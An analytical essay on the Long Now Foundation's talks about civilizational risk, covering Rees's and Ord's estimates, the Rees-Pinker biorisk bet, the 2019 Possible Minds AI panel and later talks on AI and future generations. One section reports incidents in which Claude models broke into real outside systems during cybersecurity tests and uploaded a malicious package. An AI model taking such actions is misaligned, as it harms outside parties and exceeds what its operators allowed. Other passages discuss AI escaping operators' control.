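In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed on which experiments with recombinant DNA they should not do. In *A Christmas message from Martin Rees*, Rees doubts that this would work again, because research is now more international and more commercial. He thinks nobody can enforce such rules worldwide, any more than they can enforce drug or tax laws.

The comparison with tax is useful, although partial enforcement is worth more than Rees implies. Suppose a million people could release a deadly pathogen and each has a one in a million chance of trying in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt that year is 63 percent. Rules that stop 99 in 100 attempts would cut the yearly chance of a release to about 1 percent, but over eighty years that still means a 55 percent chance of at least one release. Stopping 99 percent of cheats would be an excellent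 result for a tax office, but the same rate isn't good enough for a pathogen that could kill millions.

Rees also worried about natural pandemics. At the dinner, he predicted that hospitals would break down and serious unrest would follow before even 1 percent of people were infected. COVID-19 arrived a year later and infected far more than that. Hospitals in northern Italy and New York were overwhelmed, but public order mostly held, so he seems to have underestimated how well people would behave.

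He was calmer about AI. He told the dinner guests that the roboticist Rodney Brooks expected it to be a long time before AI was a greater worry than "general stupidity". Rees expected the fastest and most dramatic changes to happen away from Earth, where robots cope better than people. He said changes there "should worry us the least". He thought that any alien intelligence humans found would most likely be electronic, and that settlers on Mars, out of reach of regulators, would begin to turn into a new species.

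Rees wanted private adventurers to go to Mars, but he didn't share Vinge's hope that space settlements would make humanity safer. "There is no planet b", he said of the climate. He wasn't worried about space, seemingly because of the distance, but distance may not do much to protect humans from beings far more capable than they are.

### Even odds and one in six

In its publicity for the 2010 talk, the Long Now Foundation reported Rees's view that civilization's chances of getting through the century intact were "about 50-50". Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, according to expanding.mind's online outline of the book. Rees and Ord were estimating different events, so the threefold difference between their figures doesn't show that Rees was more pessimistic.

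A nuclear war that killed a billion people would badly damage civilization, even if the survivors rebuilt everything within two centuries. Ord would not count that war as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would recover.

Suppose both estimates are right, and any existential catastrophe would also mean that civilization was no longer intact. The chance of a disaster from which humanity recovers is then

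1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3.

The chance that a disaster turns out to be existential, if one happens, is

(1/6) ÷ (1/2) = 1/3.

Out of 600 possible centuries, civilization stays intact in 300, suffers a disaster but recovers in 200, and permanently loses its future in 100. The two estimates are therefore consistent if about one in three such disasters would be permanent. That proportion is high, given how often societies have recovered in the past. This is largely because Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten, and people might be unable to recover from losing control to machines. He puts the risk from nuclear war at only about one in 1,000.

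Neither Rees nor Ord derived his overall figure from a record of past cases, so the calculation shows only that their figures don't conflict. The figures also cover slightly different periods, because Rees's century ends in 2100 and Ord's hundred years began around 2020.

Writers who repeat Rees's estimate often change what it is about. In *Our Final Century*, it was about whether "our present civilisation" would survive. Undark's *On Humanity’s Tenuous Future* instead refers to humanity's "marginal chance of surviving" the century. A podcast summary from CSER, the Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk that Rees helped to found, gives human beings a 50 percent chance. Yetman (2026), in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds*, also writes of even odds that "we'd survive". A 50 percent chance of extinction really would contradict Ord, because extinction is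 one kind of existential catastrophe and can't be more likely than all kinds combined.

The gap between a catastrophe and extinction is often much wider than in this example. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports forecasts from a 2022 tournament on the risks to humanity by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, gave a median chance of 0.8 percent for a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen and 0.01 percent for extinction. Specialists in biological risk gave 3 percent and 1 percent. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that superforecasters expect roughly one in 80 such catastrophes to cause extinction, and specialists one in three.

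Natural history supports the superforecasters. *Exaggerating the risks*, a series critical of Ord, finds only one confirmed case of disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island. But nobody designed that disease to kill, and superforecasters can be badly wrong about new technology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they gave only a 2.3 percent chance of AI achieving the gold-level result it reached at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

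### Pinker's good news and the $400 bet

Steven Pinker argued for optimism in the series in March 2018, ten months before Rees's second talk. According to Brand's summary, the Long Now Foundation's *A New Enlightenment* (2018), he showed that most things people care about, except the climate, have improved greatly over the last few centuries. His examples included health, education, freedom from violence, and happiness. He credited reason, science and humanism, working through institutions such as democracy, markets and a free press. Even a hostile listener, who called Pinker a "Candide impersonator" in *Stephen Pinker Getting Better All the Time*, accepted that literacy had risen and deaths from famine and infectious disease had fallen.

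Pinker thought progress came from human effort, not automatically, and would probably continue if people kept applying reason and science to their problems. He also thought pessimists have an unfair advantage with audiences because they sound helpful, while optimists sound like salesmen.

In his joint article with Pinker, Rees accepts the trends but argues that one sudden loss can erase a long run of gains. If a measure of welfare rises by 1 percent a year for fifty years, it ends 64 percent higher. A disaster that then halves it leaves it 18 percent below where it started, though a chart of the trend would have shown steady growth until then. Pinker agrees that wars and pandemics have a "thick tail", which means that extreme cases are unlikely but not astronomically so. The two mainly disagree about how likely a man-made disaster is.

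Rees and Pinker had already bet on this through Long Bets, the foundation's public register of predictions and wagers. Rees predicted that a single case of bioterror or bioerror, beginning by the end of 2020, would cause a million casualties within six months. Pinker took the other side in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity, and Rees said he fervently hoped to lose.

In *Wuhan wager*, Ridley quotes Rees's reasons from the Long Bets site. Rees was mainly concerned with how many people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe by 2020. He expected thousands or even millions, including "individual weirdos" like those who write computer viruses. Pinker replied that doomsday predictions are easy to make and had always failed. He argued that an extreme event that has never happened is unlikely to happen soon, and that few people want senseless destruction and fewer still have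 the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug. This is a good argument about terrorists, but a much weaker one about accidents, because skilled scientists who mean no harm can still have them.

COVID-19 then killed far more than a million people. The wager excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. In the first week of January 2021, most experts thought it had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. He and Rees agreed that the evidence was too weak and put off the decision.

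They set new terms in 2022, according to Ridley, a science writer and prominent supporter of the theory that the virus leaked from a Wuhan laboratory. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven named public health agencies had said that a lab origin was more likely than not. The forecasting site Metaculus had a question with the same terms, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim*, and its users put the chance at 2 percent. Ridley reviewed the eleven agencies in December 2024 and expected none of them to say this.

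Pinker won on those terms. In *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, Pinker (2024) was already referring to "my winning the bet" that December, though he added that it did not settle the scientific question. By then, both men leaned towards a lab leak. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted that way, and Pinker put the probability at 0.6, although proof of a lab leak would have lost him the bet.

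The origin of the virus is still in dispute. In January 2025, Klepper (2025) reported in *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* that the agency favored a lab origin, but with low confidence. The CIA's assessment came after the deadline, and the CIA is not a public health agency. In June 2025, the World Health Organization's advisory group on new pathogens reached the opposite conclusion. Members of the group explain in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

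Even an undisputed win for Pinker would have been weak evidence that the danger is small. If the chance of a man-made biological disaster between 2003 and 2020 was 10 percent, Pinker's side would have had a 90 percent chance of winning, but at the same rate, the chance of such a disaster over the following eighty years would be about 37 percent.

### Rees on AI since 2023

Rees has since treated AI more seriously than he did at the dinner. The Center for AI Safety lists him as a signer of its 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But he doesn't seem to think extinction is the most likely harm.

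Parallel Parliament's *Lord Rees of Ludlow debates involving the Department for Business and Trade* (2026) contains Rees's June 2026 speech in a House of Lords debate on the case for a general AI bill. He said that when experts such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton talk of human extinction, this "may be an exaggeration". He was less concerned about a takeover by superintelligence than about the failure or sabotage of electricity grids, GPS and the internet, which could cause "a societal breakdown that cascades globally". He called this the biggest scare of the coming decades.

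This is consistent with his signature, since someone can think extinction unlikely and still want governments to guard against it. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), a study in *The Lancet* similarly treats both dangers as unlikely but potentially apocalyptic.

The July 2024 crash of Windows computers was a mild example of what Rees fears. He distinguishes sabotage from takeover, but the two may be hard to tell apart in practice. An AI system that escaped its operators' control could attack the same networks that a criminal would, and people trying to restore the power might not know at first which one was responsible.

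Rees also repeated to the Lords that such dangers are harder to regulate than atomic bombs. That is true of cyber criminals. But companies train the most capable AI models in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, so governments can find and inspect these sites. Once someone has copied a finished model, controlling it becomes more like controlling a virus.

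## Later talks on artificial intelligence and on duties to future generations

Six weeks after Rees's second talk, the foundation devoted an evening to AI. John Brockman, who runs the online salon Edge, had just published *Possible Minds*, a collection of twenty-five essays on the subject. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Possible Minds* (2019), he interviewed three of the contributors at the SFJAZZ Center on February 25, 2019: Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who studies how small children learn; and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran MIT's AI laboratory for ten years and founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum. Kevin Kelly led the discussion afterwards.

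### Three views of the danger

Russell was the most worried of the three. In a clip from the evening, the Long Now Foundation's *The purpose that we put into the machine*, he warns that people must give a machine the purpose they really want, "otherwise we're toast". The danger he has in mind requires no malice, because a machine pursues its goal by whatever means work, and a more capable machine can find more means that its designers never considered.

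Russell's example was the software that chooses what people see on social media. According to a guest's notes on some of the speakers' remarks, in steve.blog's *The Long Now Panel on Possible Minds* (2019), he said that designers set the software to get as many clicks as possible and expect it to learn what each user likes. But it can also get clicks by changing the user. People with extreme views are more predictable, so making users more extreme brings in more clicks.

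Suppose a user clicks on 5 of every 100 ordinary posts. The same user clicks on only 3 of every 100 extreme posts in the first month, but on 10 of every 100 in each later month, after acquiring a taste for them. Software that maximizes clicks in the current month will choose ordinary posts. Over a year, at 100 posts a month, ordinary posts would get 60 clicks and extreme posts 113, so software that maximizes clicks over the year will choose extreme posts, even if nobody programmed it to radicalize users.

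Russell then claimed that this algorithm "has destroyed the EU, NATO and democracy" with 50 lines of code. But NATO has gained three members since then, and some experimental evidence also counts against him. During the 2020 American election, the political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent less time on the sites, but their political attitudes hardly changed. The experiment was too short to show what ten years of such software does to a country. Still, the mechanism Russell describes is much more convincing than his account of the damage.

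His remedy is to make machines less sure of themselves. As Aventine explains in introducing an interview with him, Russell thinks designers should build a basic uncertainty into superintelligent machines, including uncertainty about what people want from them. A small calculation shows why this might help. Suppose a machine has a plan that its owner would probably like. It gives an 80 percent chance that the plan is worth 10 points to the owner and a 20 percent chance that it would cost the owner 30. The machine has three choices:

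- go ahead: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2
- do nothing: 0
- ask first, and stop if the owner objects: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The machine does best by asking. If it were certain that the plan was good, asking would score 10, the same as going ahead without asking, and it would gain nothing by letting anyone stop it. The calculation assumes that the owner can tell a good plan from a bad one, which becomes a large assumption once the machine is much cleverer than the owner.

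Gopnik doubted that machines were anywhere near that point. She said that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, was good at finding statistical patterns in huge sets of data but had proved limited at thinking up new ideas. She also said that three- and four-year-olds work out causes better than the best scientists. A few weeks later, in *What AI Is Still Far From Figuring Out*, Gopnik (2019) wrote that AI seemed unlikely to bring either immortality or the end of the world, at least in the near future.

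The Long Now Foundation's *Alison Gopnik on the long term future of AI* gives Gopnik's view that AI will bring profound changes that people won't notice. That fits a position she took later, which the writer Ian Leslie describes in introducing an interview with her. She and her co-authors argue that AI is a "cultural technology" like the library or the printing press, a new way to organize and pass on what people know, and that it is a mistake to think of it as an agent. A technology can have enormous effects without being an agent, as printing did in Europe.

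Brooks thought people overestimate machines because they judge them as they judge each other. Someone who can translate a contract can almost certainly explain what a contract is for, so it is reasonable to infer general competence from one performance. That inference fails for a machine, which may translate superbly but be unable to do any related task. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, Brooks (2015) had argued that this error distorts estimates of both the promise and the danger of AI. He also blamed words such as "think" and "intelligence", which people use with many meanings at once.

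He also made a less reassuring point on stage. Machines use far more energy than a child does to learn something, but once one machine has learned it, anyone can copy the skill effortlessly, and can copy a flaw just as easily.

The three disagreed less than it seems. Russell argued about what would happen if very capable machines had the wrong purpose, while Gopnik and Brooks mostly argued that such machines were a long way off. All three could have been right in 2019. But the argument that such machines are far off gets weaker as machines improve, and Gopnik's point about new ideas holds up poorly because AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics. Her later claim, that AI is no more an agent than a library is, doesn't depend on how capable AI is.

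### A library that breaks into other buildings

Four incidents that the AI company Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 counted against that claim. In these incidents, its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but the tests had been mistakenly connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything in the four cases.

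Unlike a library, which can lend someone a book on burglary but can't break into a building, these models took a series of steps towards a goal in places where nobody wanted them to be. "Agent" is the ordinary word for something that does that, whatever else the models are. Gopnik could fairly reply that people caused the trouble by misconfiguring the tests and giving the models false information. But people will keep making such mistakes, and Russell's point is that the mistakes do more harm when machines are capable.

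Russell's remedy would have helped here. If success in an exercise earns 1 point and breaking into a real company loses 100, then even with a 5 percent chance that the target is real, the expected value of going ahead is 0.95 − 5, or about −4 points. A model that accounted for that chance would have stopped to ask whether the target was real.

Brooks was half right. A human tester with the same hacking skill would very likely have realized that the target was real, so the models had performance without competence, as he warned. But he took that gap as a reason to be calmer about AI, and in these tests the gap created the danger. None of the incidents came close to threatening humanity, but they are a small, clear example of the failure Russell described.

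### Votes for people who don't exist yet

A machine that asks people for permission can't ask those who haven't been born. The public philosopher Roman Krznaric took up their interests in October 2020, when the pandemic had moved the talks online. In *Becoming a Better Ancestor*, Krznaric (2020) began with the hopeful claim that people can switch in an instant from thinking about the next few seconds to thinking about the next few centuries. On this view, short-term thinking is a habit that societies encourage, and they could encourage long-term thinking instead.

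He called the habit "the tyranny of the now". At a Cambridge event the following year, described in Jesus College, Cambridge's *Jesus College Perspectives* (2021), he blamed it on round-the-clock news, the latest tweet and the buy-now button. He thought it was behind both climate change and the failure to plan for a pandemic. In RNZ's *Roman Krznaric* (2020), a radio interview from the month after the Long Now talk, he complained that people use the future as a dumping ground for today's problems.

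Krznaric's moral argument rests on a comparison he made in an interview with MBS.works (2021). He said he had come to see that the living disenfranchise future generations in something like the way that societies have disenfranchised women and people of colour. Future people will live with today's decisions about carbon, nuclear waste and public debt but have no say in them.

Krznaric's comparison between future generations and women denied the vote is powerful but not exact. Those women could march and go on hunger strike, which people not yet born cannot do. A more awkward difference is that today's decisions affect which people will exist. Fifty years of a different energy policy would change where people work and whom they meet, and so which children they have. Hardly anyone alive in 2200 could truthfully say that a better policy would have improved their own life, because under that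 policy other people would have been born instead. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Krznaric can still say that it is wrong to leave behind a world in which lives go badly, whoever ends up living them, and most people would probably agree. But that wrong is not quite the same as denying a particular woman her vote.

In his book *The Good Ancestor*, Krznaric takes another argument from Parfit. Someone who shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a stranger can't use the distance as an excuse, and the same is true of distance in time.

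The book's proposals are mostly about institutions. Krznaric admires Wales, which since 2016 has had a commissioner for future generations who can advise and criticize public bodies but can't overrule them. He favours citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people chosen by lot study a problem and recommend a policy, and lawsuits on behalf of the young. He also describes a Japanese practice called Future Design. In the town of Yahaba, some residents discussed local policy as themselves, while others put on ceremonial robes and spoke as residents of 2060. The second group asked for bolder plans. Krznaric also recommends habits of mind such as "cathedral thinking", which means starting projects that nobody now alive will see finished.

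### How this differs from longtermism

Krznaric came closer to longtermism than most speakers in the series, which never featured the leading longtermists. He and the longtermists even use similar numbers. *The Good Ancestor* estimates that 6.75 trillion people will be born over the next 50,000 years, or 135 million a year. That is nearly 900 for each person alive in 2020, close to MacAskill's rough figure of 1,000.

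Krznaric uses the total number of future people to show how badly they outnumber the living, who ignore their interests. His argument would work with a much smaller number, since it is unjust to dump waste on even one generation. Longtermists use the total to calculate the future's value, so they consider a future with twice as many good lives roughly twice as valuable.

This affects how they rank dangers. Krznaric's summary of his talk mentions public health, technological risks and the ecological crisis together, and warns of "civilizational breakdown", which means collapse rather than extinction. Boston University's *The Good Ancestor* (2020), an announcement for a webinar he gave that July, adds threats from AI to the list. Krznaric gives extinction no special place on it, whereas most longtermists do because extinction is the one disaster that no later generation can repair.

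Krznaric and longtermists also look to different people for help. In FUTURES Podcast's *Cultivating Long Term Thinking w/ Roman Krznaric*, Krznaric describes a growing global movement of "time rebels" who think a hundred, a thousand or ten thousand years ahead. Longtermists have put more of their effort into research, philanthropy and placing specialists in jobs where they might reduce a particular risk.

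A longtermist would reply to Krznaric that a commissioner for future generations is of little use if humanity soon goes extinct. By his own figure, lowering the chance of imminent extinction by one in a million would save an expected 6.75 million future lives. Few of the reforms he recommends could match that, and someone who takes the unborn as seriously as he does should want to know which projects help the greatest number of them.

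The reply depends on MacAskill's premise that it is a loss when good lives never begin. Krznaric's comparison doesn't require that premise. A person denied a vote has a complaint, but if humanity died out, there would be nobody in 2200 to complain. Anyone who thinks this makes extinction less bad has a disagreement with longtermists that more arithmetic won't settle.

There is less disagreement about who should act. MacAskill has co-written a paper proposing citizens' assemblies on the future and legislative bodies to represent it, which Krznaric could endorse. An assembly seems a good way to decide how much to spend on flood defences for 2100, since the question is largely about fairness between generations. It would be poor at checking whether a laboratory is handling a virus safely or whether an AI model will stop when instructed, because that work requires inspectors with technical training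 and the power to arrive unannounced.

### AI in the talks of 2025 and 2026

By 2025, most of the audience had used AI, and the foundation invited several people to talk about it. Kim Carson, who had worked on AI for education at IBM, spoke at The Interval in April. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Inspired by Intelligence* (2025), she asked whether AI had come to remind people who they are, and avoided both utopian and dystopian stories. She described using personalized chatbots as creative partners, and treated AI as a mirror that shows people their own abilities. She concluded that society needs "more imagination" and less optimization.

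This is sensible advice for someone deciding how to use a chatbot. It is less helpful for understanding systems that work for hours unsupervised because, unlike a mirror, they keep acting when nobody is there.

Before Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, gave his September talk, the Long Now Foundation published the essay *Life, Intelligence, Consciousness*, in which he objects to critics who insist that AI is fake whatever it manages to do. He thinks life itself is a form of computation. *What Is Intelligence?*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a discussion of his book at Harvard, traces this idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out around 1950 that anything able to reproduce must carry instructions and the machinery to read and copy them.

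Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues tested how self-copying might start. They filled a computer with thousands of short strings of random code. The computer repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated them again. After millions of these encounters, strings that could copy themselves often appeared and took over. Agüera y Arcas argues that larger living things arose when smaller ones merged, a process biologists call symbiogenesis, and he sees AI as the next merger. In his account, mergers increase intelligence because the partners have to predict each other's behaviour and, once joined, can compute many things at the same time.

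Brand had expressed a similar hope in his praise for *Possible Minds*, reproduced on Edge's *Special Events* page, where he wrote that "intelligences born and intelligences made have a lot to offer each other". They may well, but the biology doesn't guarantee that they will do so on good terms. The self-copying strings in the experiment took over by overwriting their neighbours. *What is Intelligence?* (2025), a web page with a transcript of the talk, compares the future role of human thought to that of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria that moved into another cell more than a billion years ago. Mitochondria have thrived, and almost every human cell contains them, but they have lost nearly all their genes and can't live on their own.

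If humanity went the same way, people might permanently lose the ability to decide their own future, even if nobody died. That would arguably be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition. The same could happen if, as Vinge suggested, superhuman machines kept people as a backup.

The AI scholar Kate Crawford focused more on the resources AI extracts from the earth. Her 2025 talk, as the Long Now Foundation describes it, traced a history from Renaissance perspective drawing to AI image models, and argued that whoever controls the means of depicting the world gains power over it. She also spoke of "metabolic rifts", in which a technology extracts more than it restores. One example was nineteenth-century farming, which the chemist Justus von Liebig accused of robbing the soil of nutrients. Another was Michael Faraday's work on insulating cables with latex, which led to the destruction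 of the forests that supplied it.

Of the speakers on collapse, Diamond is the closest to her, because he talks about eroded soils and insulated elites. Her examples show that new technologies can ruin particular places, but in each case industry found a substitute, using artificial fertilizer for the soil and plastic for the cables. It is still unclear whether cleaner power and better chips can do the same for AI fast enough.

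Indy Johar, who spoke in 2026, treated AI as one pressure among several. He expected climate shocks to trigger one another across borders while AI changed the value of human work, and he thought nobody could predict the result. He proposed "civilizational optionality", which means keeping enough slack that a society still has choices after several shocks at once. He hoped that people and machines together could manage harder discussions than people can alone.

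Slack matters most when a second shock arrives before a society has recovered from the first. If shocks come at random, on average once every ten years, and recovery takes five years, the chance of another during the recovery is 1 − e^(−5/10), or 39 percent. If they come every five years on average, the chance is 63 percent, and halving the recovery time would return it to 39 percent. This is a more formal version of Orlov's case for potatoes and relatives, and it also resembles the concern for humanity's lost potential in the definition of existential risk. It leaves open which options to keep, and keeping the world safe from engineered plagues requires closing some off.

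The foundation announced another conversation for October 22, 2026, between Agüera y Arcas and the writer and broadcaster Baratunde Thurston. The Long Now Foundation's *On Interdependence* (2026) proposes that cooperation, rather than dominance, will shape humanity's survival over the next 10,000 years. Thurston contributes the idea, drawn from Indigenous thought, that all living things depend on each other.

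Russell's subject in 2019 was the loss of human control over AI. The foundation doesn't mention it in describing the talks by Carson, Agüera y Arcas, Crawford and Johar, or in announcing the conversation with Thurston. It may still have come up, since the publicity is only a few paragraphs and the events included an hour of talk and questions. But their main themes were different. People who think of AI as a mirror will ask what we do with it, while those who think of it as a partner will ask how to get along with it. Crawford's work does raise the question of which companies and governments control AI, though Russell would add that even they might not control it.
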